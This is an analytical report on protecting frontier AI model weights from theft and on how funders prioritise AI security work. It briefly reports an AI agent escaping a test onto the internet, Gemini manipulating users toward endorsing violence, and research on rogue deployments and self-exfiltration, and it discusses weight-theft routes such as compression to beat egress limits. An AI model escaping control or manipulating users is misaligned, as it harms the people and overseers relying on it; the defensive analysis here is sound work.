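Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that no head of a frontier developer has 50 employees whom they could trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such employees, the chance that at least one would steal them is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). With five, it falls to about 10%. To get the same 10% with 50 people, the developer would have to be about 99.8% sure of each one. The 98% figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but the risk grows with the number of people who can copy the weights.

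The developer could cut that number without sending most of the researchers away. At SL3, RAND would let up to 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave, but would let only 20 make copies. Some of the experts insisted on reducing access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

If the new arrangements stop OC3 insiders, the developer reaches SL3. Its suppliers and staff are then tied as the weakest routes for an attack, and it has to strengthen both to reach SL4. RAND generally advises completing one level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. However, a developer that must move up several levels within a few years should start early on any measure that takes a long time to build.

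Rating an organisation's security by its weakest route is a simplification, because many attacks get the intruder only part of the way, and a second layer of defence may stop them there. If two layers each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, an attacker gets past both only one time in a hundred. This doesn't apply when an employee can copy the file directly, because there is no second layer.

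### Limits of the framework

The feasibility scores are judgements rather than measured success rates. RAND's experts mostly agreed about the three weaker classes and about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and especially about side channels and large stocks of zero-days. Their views on whether an attacker could reconstruct a model's weights by sending it many questions ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Only six of the 32 experts were government national security staff, the group most likely to have seen secret state operations.

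The experts also disagreed about how well the defences would work. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would mean that most of the money spent on going beyond SL3 is wasted. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case SL5 will not provide the protection its definition describes. A funder considering work on SL4 or SL5 should treat the level definitions as goals and ask for evidence that the proposed measures would achieve them.

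RAND suspects that its scores underestimate the threat. Several of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known attacks would miss them. The scores also assume a company with only basic protection, so a developer at SL3 or SL4 can't use them to estimate how much risk remains.

Because the framework covers only theft, some of its strongest defences would do little against sabotage. A limit on outgoing data slows a thief who has to move terabytes, but a saboteur sends data in, and may need to send very little. The SolarWinds attackers, for example, did their damage by altering software. Other measures help against both, such as requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code and regularly comparing the software in use with a trusted copy. A developer worried about secret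 loyalties would have to draw up its own list of attack routes and score them.

Most of the analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government that wants to steal the weights unnoticed. A government that uses its powers against companies in its own country is harder to resist, because it can compel their staff and suppliers to cooperate. RAND warns that developers under such governments will find it significantly harder to protect their weights than its security levels imply.

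Finally, RAND measured attackers in people, months and dollars when AI systems could do little of an attacker's work. The long simulated attack that Britain's AI Security Institute priced at about $46 is well within an OC1 budget, although a simulation is easier to attack than a defended company. The classes can still apply because they cover any operation comparable to one by a team of the stated size. Even an amateur working alone is an OC3 attacker if their AI tools can do the work of ten experienced professionals. The descriptions of who belongs in each class will go out of date sooner than the classes, so a developer that chose its level in 2024 by asking who might attack needs to check what those attackers can do now.

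## Ranking the security problems

A developer can use RAND's levels to decide which defences to install. Many security problems have no finished solution yet, and funders and researchers have to choose which of these to work on, because work on one takes people away from another. They usually compare problems on importance (how much a solution would reduce the risk), neglectedness (how few people already work on the problem) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). Two detailed rankings each use only two of these criteria, and they disagree sharply about some problems.

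### A shortlist based on neglect

In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver picks out important problems that few people work on. The shortlist is a personal view based on what Chaver calls a "relatively shallow investigation". According to the Coefficient Giving staff page *Abbey Chaver*, Chaver makes AI security grants at that organisation, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Before joining in September 2025, Chaver worked at start-ups, including on software for catching fraud and prompt injection (slipping hostile instructions into text that a model reads).

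Chaver first divided the field into three categories: protecting AI systems and computing power from people who would steal or misuse them, protecting computer systems from rogue AI (AI that acts without its developer's authorisation), and responding to AI's hacking abilities, for example by repairing the software that runs power grids. Chaver left out work that depends heavily on machine learning research, such as interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.

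Within each category, Chaver listed the organisations working on each problem and estimated how many people at each had contributed:

| Problem | Example of the work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|---|
| **On the shortlist** | | |
| Theft of weights and algorithms | Putting SL5 protection into practice | 30–40 |
| Tampering with models | Tracing where training data came from | 30–50 |
| Authorisation to prevent misuse | Checking who is using or developing a model | 2–10 |
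| Secure verification of computing | Confirming what a data centre's chips are doing | 20–30 |
| Safe use of untrusted AI workers | Detailed permissions for AI agents | 5–15 |
| Rogue deployments | Watching for unauthorised use of a developer's chips | 1–5 |
| **Left off** | | |
| Evaluating AI's hacking abilities | Standard tests of hacking skill | 70–80 |
| Recognising AI-run attacks | A system for reporting incidents | 5–10 |
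| Securing AI-written code | Automated testing and review | 120–150 |
| Securing critical infrastructure | Rewriting its software in a safer programming language | 150–200 |
| Helping people tell real content from fake | Watermarks on AI output | 150–200 |

Chaver counts theft and tampering as one problem, which makes five on the shortlist. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced these five with existential risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time staff. The midpoints of the ranges for each problem total 119, but only if tampering is included. One version of the list in the post mentions only theft, and a reader who relied on it would think the field was about a third smaller.

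The argument for favouring neglected problems is that the first few people to work on a problem can take the easiest opportunities, so a newcomer adds more than they would in a crowded field. Chaver accepts that red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), evaluations of hacking ability and the protection of critical infrastructure are important, but leaves them off the shortlist because they already have money, people and attention, and expects the American government and an OpenAI fund to supply more. Chaver thinks hardly anyone outside the AI safety community will work on containing rogue AI, partly because many policymakers do not yet take the idea seriously.

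The head-counts do not fully explain the choices. Recognising AI-run attacks has only 5 to 10 contributors, far fewer than protecting weights, but Chaver left it out along with the rest of its well-resourced category. A funder looking for neglected work should check it separately. Head-counts are also hard to interpret without knowing roughly how large the task is. Five people could be enough to draft a plan for responding to a rogue deployment, whereas securing a country's infrastructure may take many more than two hundred.

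The estimates also miss unpublished research. Developers have good reasons to keep their security work private, so the true figures could be much higher for problems they handle themselves. Chaver gives no importance scores either, which makes it hard for readers who disagree with the list to tell which judgement they dispute.

Tractability has little influence on the ranking. Chaver says the problems are "not necessarily easy to solve" and wants people to break them down and find out what is feasible. Chaver considers several objections reasonable, including that a superintelligent AI could evade any protection, that cost or the manipulation of staff could defeat the effort, and that better security could provoke a pre-emptive strike. A state that can no longer steal a rival's technology might attack the rival before it gains a decisive lead.

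Chaver replies that security has better-defined problems and more established techniques than much other AI safety research. Security measures also depend less on how an AI system works inside, so they should remain useful if something replaces today's language models. Choosing the wrong problem would set a researcher back less than it might seem, because the five problems require similar skills and someone who finds one intractable can move to another.

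### A survey based on tractability

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists two questions on behalf of IAPS, one of which was whether extra money would bring progress. They listed 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure, and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew about. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

The respondents rated each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

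- **Importance:** solving the area's main challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra investment over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

For each area, O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for the two statements and multiplied the averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either statement and ranked the other 76. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25. Six of the top ten areas involve evaluating dangerous capabilities.

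Security engineering did much worse on promise than on importance. The table compares four security areas with evaluations of hacking ability, and the importance ranks come from sorting the published averages:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank by importance | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | Joint 3rd | 44th |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | Joint 7th | 41st |
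| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | Joint 7th | 23rd |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | Joint 11th | 31st |
| Evaluating hacking abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | Joint 11th | 5th |

Respondents considered protecting the weights and their encryption keys exactly as important as evaluating hacking abilities, but the two are 26 places apart in the ranking because their tractability scores differ by one point.

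Multiplication also favours areas with two middling scores over areas with one high and one low score. Defending against poisoned data and backdoors scored 3.75 on both statements, for a promise of 14.06. Access control's scores also add up to 7.5, but their product is 13.06, so it ranks eight places lower. The formula also treats "agree" (4) as worth exactly twice "disagree" (2), although the answers don't show that respondents meant this. Promise is therefore a convenient way to sort the areas, but it does not estimate how much risk a dollar removes.

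### Why respondents doubted that $10 million would be enough

O'Brien and colleagues attribute the low tractability scores to the fact that many of the security areas combine hardware, software and machine learning, and that progress means building things that work in real data centres. A small team with access to a model can write a new test of its abilities in months, whereas verifying the origin of every chip and piece of firmware (the software built into a device) takes the cooperation of many manufacturers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that some security improvements could come fairly quickly with coordinated effort, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

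The score for access control is more surprising, because a developer can let fewer people copy its weights without inventing anything. But the survey described the area as research that goes beyond standard tools, for example on minimal, provably correct interfaces to the weights. A respondent could doubt that $10 million would produce those and still think ordinary access restrictions were cheap and effective. Outside money also has limited influence here, since only the developer can change its own systems.

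Each of these scores comes from very few respondents. Four rated access control, four rated weight security, and six or seven rated each of the other two problems. Access control would have ranked 34th instead of 44th if one of its four raters had scored its tractability one point higher. Of the respondents who described their background, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main expertise, and the published figures do not show how many had run security for a large organisation.

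Averages also hide disagreement. Data centre security scored 3.43 for tractability, close to neutral, but the variance among its seven respondents was 2.29, compared with 0.44 for overseeing AI agents. The data centre average reflects a split between optimists and pessimists more than a shared expectation of moderate progress. Four of the ten areas with the most disagreement concerned hardware or infrastructure security.

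### Spending less or spending differently

A low tractability score is a good reason not to give $10 million to "supply-chain integrity" and expect results in two years, but it doesn't show that the area deserves less money overall. O'Brien and colleagues themselves recommend coordinated programmes in AI-specific security that cost more than $10 million and last two to five years, and suggest that governments are best placed to pay for them.

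However, the survey doesn't show that larger programmes would succeed. Nobody asked the respondents what $100 million over five years would achieve, and some may have thought no amount of money would solve the problems. A funder needs separate evidence that a larger programme would work, such as a working prototype or an engineering plan that sceptical specialists have reviewed.

*AI Integrity* (2026) helps show where large sums are most useful. It separates defences against ordinary attackers, which rely on known engineering practice, from defences against the most capable states' top operations (OC5), which involve unsolved research problems. For these problems, it recommends new programmes at advanced research projects agencies, government bodies that fund risky research with large potential benefits. Each of the four security areas in the survey includes both kinds of work, so a single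 score for an area gives a funder little guidance.

Developers should therefore pay for the parts that use existing techniques, and government agencies can take on the long research programmes. A small funder can pay for the step in between, defining a problem narrowly enough that an engineer could estimate its cost. Chaver wants the same work done on the shortlist. Small funders without a larger partner to take over afterwards have more reason to follow the survey's ranking and choose something else.

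### Lists with other aims

Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invites applications for security grants and puts more emphasis on preventing any one organisation from controlling AI. It lists three areas of work: using AI to find software flaws, building systems with mathematically provable security, and decentralising AI and computing. Decentralisation includes computing centres owned by communities or individuals, where people could run models outside central control. The institute says it is changing the programme's focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round, so future grants may not follow this list.

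Decentralisation conflicts with some of the other priorities. Each additional place that stores a model gives thieves another target, and developers cannot monitor misuse on machines they don't control. People who mainly fear foreign spies will want the weights stored in fewer places, while those who mainly fear domination by one company or government may accept more theft in exchange for wider access. More research on security techniques will not resolve this disagreement, because the two groups are worried about different outcomes.

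*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists confidential computing and dedicated hardware for protecting weights among its technical topics. It also includes methods for assessing how well an organisation protects its AI assets, which would help funders tell whether other security work had succeeded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends research on protections built into open-weight models. This overlaps with Chaver's authorisation problem, although some of Chaver's proposed solutions would put the safeguards in the chips instead.

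### Where the lists agree and why they differ

The table shows how three of the lists treat each problem. For O'Brien and colleagues' list, it gives the promise rank of the areas that most closely match each problem.

| Problem | Chaver | O'Brien and colleagues | Foresight Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Shortlisted | 23rd (confidential computing), 31st (weights and keys), 44th (access control) | Named, as confidential computing |
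| Theft of algorithms | Shortlisted | No separate area | Not named |
| Tampering and backdoors | Shortlisted | 36th (defences), 52nd (detection) | Named, as backdoor detection |
| Misuse of models outside the developer's control | Shortlisted | No close match | Not named |
| Verifying how chips are used | Shortlisted | 49th (monitoring built into hardware) | Partly, as cryptography for audits and cooperation |
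| Untrusted AI workers | Shortlisted | 4th (overseeing agents), 15th (controlling untrusted models) | Not named |
| Rogue deployments | Shortlisted | 58th (stopping models from copying themselves out) | Not named |
| Evaluating hacking abilities | Left out as well resourced | 5th | Funded in the past |
| Critical infrastructure | Left out as well resourced | Outside the survey's scope | Named |
| Supply chains | Not listed separately | 41st | Not named |
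| Decentralised computing | Not listed | Not listed | Named |

All three lists include some way of protecting weights, and the survey's respondents gave it high importance scores, though its promise was middling. Work on untrusted AI workers has an even stronger case because it does well on all three criteria. Chaver found only 5 to 15 contributors to this work, and respondents thought that $10 million would bring real progress in overseeing agents and in controlling untrusted models. The work may not stay neglected, because companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. The Singapore document calls the safety and security of agents a key bottleneck to AI adoption.

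The survey respondents and Chaver disagree most about evaluations of hacking ability. Respondents judged whether more money would produce progress, while Chaver judged whether other people would provide it. They could both be right, and a grant for evaluations would then pay for useful work that somebody else would have funded anyway. O'Brien and colleagues argue that dangerous-capability evaluations remain underfunded. The respondents' ratings didn't measure existing spending, but five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people. This is some evidence against leaving evaluations to other funders, though researchers in any field might say that their own work lacks funding.

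Some problems are missing from a list because of how it was compiled. The survey had no separate area for protecting algorithmic insights, so respondents could not rate that problem on its own. It also covered only work on or around the model itself, which excluded power grids. It did include ways to limit the concentration of power in AI, the concern behind much of Foresight Institute's call, but too few people rated that area to rank it. A problem's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that specialists consider it unimportant.

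The lists also go out of date at different speeds. The survey closed in March 2025, well before an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and onto the internet, and respondents might now rate the containment of AI systems differently. Estimates of neglect can go out of date even faster, because funders act on them. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Chaver describes mapping the research that AI security needed, estimating how many people worked on each part, and then starting to fill the most pressing gaps. As those gaps are filled, the original head-counts become less useful to later funders.

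## Choosing where to put money and people

Filling a gap in AI security takes both money and people who can do the work, and the people are often harder to find. A funder also has to decide whether to pay for research, train engineers, back a company, or try to get developers and governments to act.

### How much money there is

The largest published figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These totals combine technical AI safety, security and field-building (bringing people and organisations into the field), with no separate figure for security, so outsiders can't tell whether security spending has grown as fast as the total.

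The individual grants it describes don't settle the question. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Epoch AI is to get $68 million over three years to track AI progress. Redwood Research, which studies AI control (the safe use of untrusted AI workers), is to get more than $70 million over two years. Chaver counts control as security in the shortlist, but other people would call it safety research.

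Other published programmes are much smaller, and most cover more than security. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, sought work on chip security in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists awards from the AI Safety Fund, which four developers and several philanthropies pay for. Foresight Institute supports several fields from one annual budget, and OpenAI set up a grant programme for people who defend computer systems. Britain's institute announced grants in *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants from a charitable fund for global catastrophic risks.

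| Programme | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy's chip security call | $2–10 million in total | Ways to verify how AI chips are used, and to stop people tampering with them (now closed) |
| AI Safety Fund's latest awards | Over $5 million to 11 grantees | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content |
| Foresight Institute | $4.5–5.5 million a year | Brain research and cooperation between AI systems, as well as security |
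| OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program | $1 million in total, in steps of $10,000 | Mainly AI tools for defenders, paid in cash or in credits for OpenAI's models |
| AI Security Institute | Up to £200,000 each for 20 projects | Protecting infrastructure and public systems that use AI |
| Founders Pledge | Over $1 million in five grants | Testing models and coordinating AI policy, with nothing for securing developers |

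Programmes that aren't labelled as security can also fund security work. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, included work on secret loyalties. A funder who searched only for security programmes would miss it and might underestimate the support for work on tampering.

### Research grants and calls for proposals

A research grant suits a project that a few people can complete without access to a developer's systems. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* suggests several, such as estimating how much it would cost to hide a large amount of computing power from inspectors, or drafting a plan for responding to an AI system that is running without oversight. The main risk is that the researchers do the work well but nobody uses it.

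Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It sped up its process partly because staff time limits its work more than money does. Limited staff time also makes large grants attractive, since a small one may take nearly as long to investigate, so small security projects could lose out. Fast decisions also require a grant-maker who can judge the work, and few people in AI safety have a background in security.

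A call for proposals makes more sense when the funder knows what it wants built but not who could build it. Longview asked for security mechanisms that would work on leading Nvidia chips within one to five years, and for teams to try to break them. Applicants first sent a summary of at most 300 words. Longview aimed to reply within a month, and to decide within three months of receiving a full application. Foresight Institute reviews applications quarterly and aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline, so someone who applies just after a deadline could wait about five months, during which developers may release a new generation of models.

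Funding calls also take up the time of applicants who get nothing. The AI Safety Fund chose its 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, so it turned down about nine in ten. A call can only reach people who already have the skills. Longview tried to address this by offering to help strong candidates plan their research and find collaborators, but for some problems very few people are qualified.

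### The shortage of people

When Open Philanthropy was looking for its security expert in 2018 and 2019, senior professionals kept telling Zabel and Muehlhauser that it was a "seller's market". Talented specialists could earn six or seven figures running large teams elsewhere. A job advising small organisations on catastrophic risk offered less prestige and didn't match any familiar job title. Zabel and Muehlhauser also found candidates hard to assess because they knew little about the field themselves.

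Not all security skills are scarce. A commenter on Zabel and Muehlhauser's post had hired security consultants without unusual difficulty, for perhaps $200 an hour or more. A funder whose grantee needs its servers set up properly can pay a consultant. But Zabel and Muehlhauser were looking for people who could work out how a state might attack an unusual target and design suitable defences. 80,000 Hours says the shortage is now worst in infrastructure security, hardware and verification. People who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of machine learning are also rare.

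80,000 Hours thinks it is easier to teach AI to a security specialist than security to an AI specialist. Most of the AI knowledge these jobs require is conceptual, and people can learn it alone or on the job. Security depends on a habit of looking at a system as an attacker would. That habit takes years of practice, and 80,000 Hours considers the problems too urgent to wait for AI specialists to acquire it. This is a careers adviser's judgement, which nobody appears to have tested by comparing the two kinds of trainee. The judgement fits jobs that need little machine learning, such as protecting a data centre, better than jobs that need a lot, such as searching a model for backdoors.

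The same reasoning lay behind a list of ten projects that a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy wanted to see. The first was a programme to teach experienced security engineers about the threats to advanced AI, perhaps through a six-week, part-time discussion group with mentors. The grant-maker thought progress on security was achievable and had heard that employers still couldn't find enough people, especially those that aren't AI developers and pay much lower salaries. The list was personal, and the grant-maker warned that the projects were not necessarily the most valuable available, so their order deserves little weight.

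### Fellowships and retraining

Intensive courses are fairly expensive. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Cybersecurity Bootcamp* records an Open Philanthropy grant of $223,134 for a four-week AI security course for twenty people. That is about $11,000 per person, not counting any wages they gave up to attend.

The *Heron AI Security Fellowship* lets experienced security professionals try AI security without leaving their jobs. For four months, they spend 8 to 30 hours a week on a research project, working remotely in small teams with expert advisers. They aim to produce a publishable result, a technical report or an open-source prototype. Applicants need a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but no AI experience. The fellowship pays $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage a team completes, which can't replace a salary, so it suits people with another income.

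Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* aims to match participants' current salaries, up to a cap, for six months to two years while they study a problem and plan a project. The first cohort is working on AI security. The funder hopes for plans that could grow to $10 million or more, but it doesn't promise to fund them. A participant could leave a good job, spend a year on a plan and then have to look for work, although Coefficient Giving says it will help them find it.

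Training fails when the people who complete it can't find suitable jobs. 80,000 Hours says the field has far more junior than senior people, so new arrivals may also lack managers. Before paying for another course, a funder should ask where earlier participants now work and how many would have entered the field anyway. If most participants can't find suitable jobs, the money would do more good helping experienced people set up organisations that can employ course graduates. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* tries to do this across AI safety, with talent scouts and a reward for anyone who refers a successful founder.

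### From a proposal to a product in use

Chaver describes three steps that security research goes through before it protects anything. First, a research institute defines a problem and proposes solutions. Engineers then turn a proposal into something usable. Finally, companies adopt it because they want it or because a standard or law requires it.

Location verification is one idea that has moved most of the way from proposal to use. It would confirm roughly where an AI chip is, making smuggled chips easier to detect. According to Chaver, IAPS was the first to promote it publicly. The American government's AI Action Plan then mentioned it, and Nvidia later developed it as a feature.

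When Longview issued its call, the idea still needed a lot of engineering to become a dependable product. A prototype existed, but it relied on parts of the computer that an attacker might control, and nobody had established how well it would resist someone who deliberately delayed its signals. Longview wanted a version that worked across whole data centres. Outsiders could do much of that work, but only Nvidia could build the result into its chips. Nvidia has now developed a feature, but it will help enforce export rules only if chip owners use it and officials have good reason to trust the readings.

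Because outside researchers depend on chipmakers in this way, Longview asked applicants to say how their work would reach real hardware. Applicants could build something ready for use, prove that an idea works, answer a technical question for later developers, or write the protocols for software that would use the mechanism. Any funder could ask the same of a security proposal. An applicant who can't say who would use the work probably has no way to get it adopted.

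Most ideas stall before anyone turns the proposal into a product. Chaver finds that research institutes are well established but that few organisations outside the developers can do the engineering, which leaves many proposals with nobody to develop them. RAND's security levels, for example, were soon widely cited, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to RAND's study in their safety policies. But referring to a framework takes little effort, and the highest level calls for technology that did not exist when RAND described it.

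Chaver suggests three kinds of organisation that could do the missing engineering. A non-profit laboratory can publish its designs for anyone to use. Longview considered giving such a laboratory $2–10 million to produce working devices within two to three years. A consultancy can build a prototype to order, which may be enough to convince policymakers that an idea is feasible, but somebody else has to manufacture it. A start-up can develop, sell and improve a product if it has customers.

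### Start-ups and standards

A start-up has to persuade people to adopt its product, because it earns nothing otherwise. But customers pay for protection against the attacks they expect now. Chaver warns that the security the market demands falls far short of what it would take to withstand the most capable states. A Google Cloud start-up programme gives some idea of where commercial interest lies. It chose 33 cybersecurity companies in six areas, ranging from protection for AI agents to encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

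Philanthropic money helps a start-up most when the product the company can sell today is a step towards the one that safety requires. A device that limits how fast data can leave a server might qualify, if commercial customers would buy a simple version and their use of it made a stronger one cheaper. Without such a link, the company is likely to build what its customers want rather than what safety requires. Longview was willing to give companies grants without taking a share of the business. Such grants let a funder pay for the harder research while investors pay for the rest.

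Standards can spread a solution to companies that would not have sought it out. Writing a standard mostly takes time from people who understand both the engineering and the industry, and Chaver lists such people among the scarcest in the field. Few technical standards are ready for legislators to adopt. A standard changes nothing unless it asks for more than companies already do, but companies have a reason to ignore it if it demands unproven technology. The SL5 Task Force, which is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into a usable standard, consults both national security specialists and frontier developers to avoid these problems.

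### Developers' own teams and government programmes

Joining a developer's security team is the most direct way to protect its models. The team has access to the real systems, and the company can pay for the defences the team chooses to install. But Chaver notes that these teams concentrate on urgent, short-term work, and according to *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, they try to avoid slowing development. Outside organisations are therefore better placed to work on defences that developers will need in a few years but have no urgent reason to build now.

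Developers also compete with those organisations for staff. 80,000 Hours says that non-profits can match ordinary security salaries but that frontier developers pay a lot. Many of the engineers a funder trains may therefore go to the developers. This still helps if they improve security there, but it doesn't build the missing organisations.

Government agencies are well suited to running long research programmes, but they have their own priorities. DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026), from the American military's research agency, sets out research challenges that draw on a workshop with eight frontier AI companies. The AI Action Plan had called for a DARPA programme on interpretability, controlling AI systems and making them robust to attack. These subjects mostly concern how models behave, so a funder who cares about the physical security of data centres or the origin of chips can't count on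 such a programme to cover them. Similarly, the British grants went to protecting society and would do little to prevent the theft of a model's weights.

Public bodies are often short of specialists too. Founders Pledge says that the British and American institutes and the European Union's AI Office need outside expertise to do their basic jobs. A fairly small grant to an outside group can therefore make a large public programme work better. The Federation of American Scientists wants the American government to set up a fellowship to recruit technical staff and faster ways to fund research on AI security. Public bodies can also lose political support. Founders Pledge fears that Britain could quickly dismantle its institute, and gave $100,000 for polling and communications to defend the country's work on AI safety.

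### When developers pay for the work that judges them

Developers have money and gain from better security research, but they also have an interest in what it finds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the AI Safety Fund, alongside philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at more than $10 million since October 2023. The fund is partly meant to enable independent tests of frontier models, which these companies make.

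The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over. The same four companies founded the forum, so an association of developers now manages money for research that may criticise them.

Some evidence suggests that grantees can still be critical. One of the 11 recipients, FAR.AI, tested Google's Gemini and found that it would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when asked directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. However, FAR.AI has other funders, including Founders Pledge, which gave it $500,000. An organisation that relied on developers for most of its income would risk more by being critical.

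Developers' money may have more influence on which questions researchers ask than on the answers they publish. Judging by their titles, none of the 11 projects examines how well a developer guards its weights or whether an employee could steal them. Several measure what AI could help an attacker do. The fund's calls for proposals were about other subjects, so this doesn't prove that the companies steered it away from their own weaknesses. Founders Pledge's five grants didn't cover developers' security either.

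A funder can reduce conflicts of interest by matching the source of the money to the task. Developers are suitable funders for tools they will use, since they want those tools to work. Anyone who judges a developer's security should get most of their income from other sources. If developers contribute, they should have no say in who receives a grant, and the grant agreement should guarantee the recipient's right to publish, with delays allowed only to give the company time to fix a flaw.

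Funders can also put pressure on their grantees. Zabel and Muehlhauser worried that if Open Philanthropy hired a security expert, grantees might feel obliged to work with that person despite their misgivings. Such an adviser could learn exactly where an organisation is vulnerable.

Coefficient Giving's influence has grown with its budget. Its staff now help decide which security problems matter, pay people to plan projects on them, and review the proposals. Researchers who think its priorities are wrong have few other places to apply, and may hesitate to say so in public. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep rejecting good proposals to concentrate on its top priorities. A smaller funder with access to independent security advice could therefore do more by looking for strong projects that Coefficient Giving has turned down than by adding to the ones it already supports.

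## Keeping model weights from being stolen

Developers can do much of the work of protecting weights with existing technology. Within months, a developer can reduce the number of ways to reach the weights, and it can then limit how fast data leaves its servers. Stopping the most capable states from stealing weights is a much larger project that requires new chips and buildings.

### What a developer can do now

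Protecting model weights starts with a search for forgotten copies, which a thief could take without getting past the main defences. The developer deletes the copies it doesn't need and keeps the rest on a few closely watched machines. Researchers then have to wait longer, because they can no longer keep a working copy beside their own experiments. Every training run also leaves new files behind, so the developer has to repeat the search or automate it.

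The next priority is to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, which RAND says AI organisations can do right away. An attacker then has fewer employees to bribe, threaten or impersonate, and a stolen password is much less useful if its owner can't open the weights. But teams that lose access have to ask a colleague for help, and an urgent repair may have to wait if the few people allowed to make it are asleep.

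Most researchers don't need a copy of the weights file. They want to run the model, train it further or measure what happens inside it, and a server can do all of this without handing over the file. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo recommends that developers harden every such interface, including the ones insiders use, so that nobody can copy the weights or alter them single-handedly. Each interface would return only a limited amount of data, and the most flexible kinds of access would exist only on air-gapped networks. Neither an employee nor a hacker with an employee's login could then copy the file. These limits most hinder researchers who study a model's inner workings, because their experiments change from week to week and read out large amounts of internal data. An interface that gave them all the access they might want could let out enough data for someone to steal the weights.

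Some people will still need direct access, and an insider-risk programme is meant to detect when one of them is about to misuse it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose that security, legal and personnel staff run the programme together and suspend a person's access when warning signs appear. They quote NIST's observation that some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues. The programme helps against bribery, extortion and planted employees. However, researchers lose some privacy, and a developer that treats disagreement as a warning sign may discourage staff from reporting safety problems.

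A developer can hire an outside team to play the part of a particular class of attacker. The team may find weaknesses that the developer's own staff missed, such as a forgotten copy of the weights or a badly configured server. In *AI Security Priorities*, specialists ranked specifications for top-tier tests of this kind second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests. They disclosed the conflict, and independent reviewers looked for signs of bias. The tests take little of researchers' time, but fixing the problems they uncover can take engineers a lot of time.

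Confidential computing adds protection while the model is running. A chip receives the key to the encrypted weights only after proving that it is running approved code. This protects the weights from a hacker who has taken over the server's operating system, but not from someone who can change the approved code. Confidential computing also makes faults harder to trace, because engineers can't look into the chip's memory.

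The specialists in *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a "secure weight module" eighth. The module would be dedicated hardware that holds the weights and resists physical attack. Developers can already buy a limited form of confidential computing, but the module still has to be designed and built.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a system in a given time, still helps after an attacker has reached the weights. For example, if the weights take up 2 terabytes, copying them out takes 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second and about 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

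The longer a theft takes, the more chances the developer has to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models a thief who runs the same risk of discovery every day. If that risk is *p*, the chance of finishing undetected after *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a daily risk of 1%, a thief who needs 2.3 days succeeds 98% of the time, and one who needs 231 days succeeds 10% of the time.

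Brown and colleagues also warn that a thief may be able to compress the weights before copying them out, by a factor of 16 or more. A factor of 16 would cut the time needed from 231 days to about 14 and raise the chance of success from 10% to 86%. They tested the performance of compressed models only at fairly small sizes, but suspect that larger models are easier to compress. A developer should therefore set its cap by the smallest version of the weights that would still be useful, not by the size of the file it stores. Brown and colleagues also recommend hiding a watermark in the weights, which takes few resources but only helps after a theft, when it can be used to trace a leaked copy.

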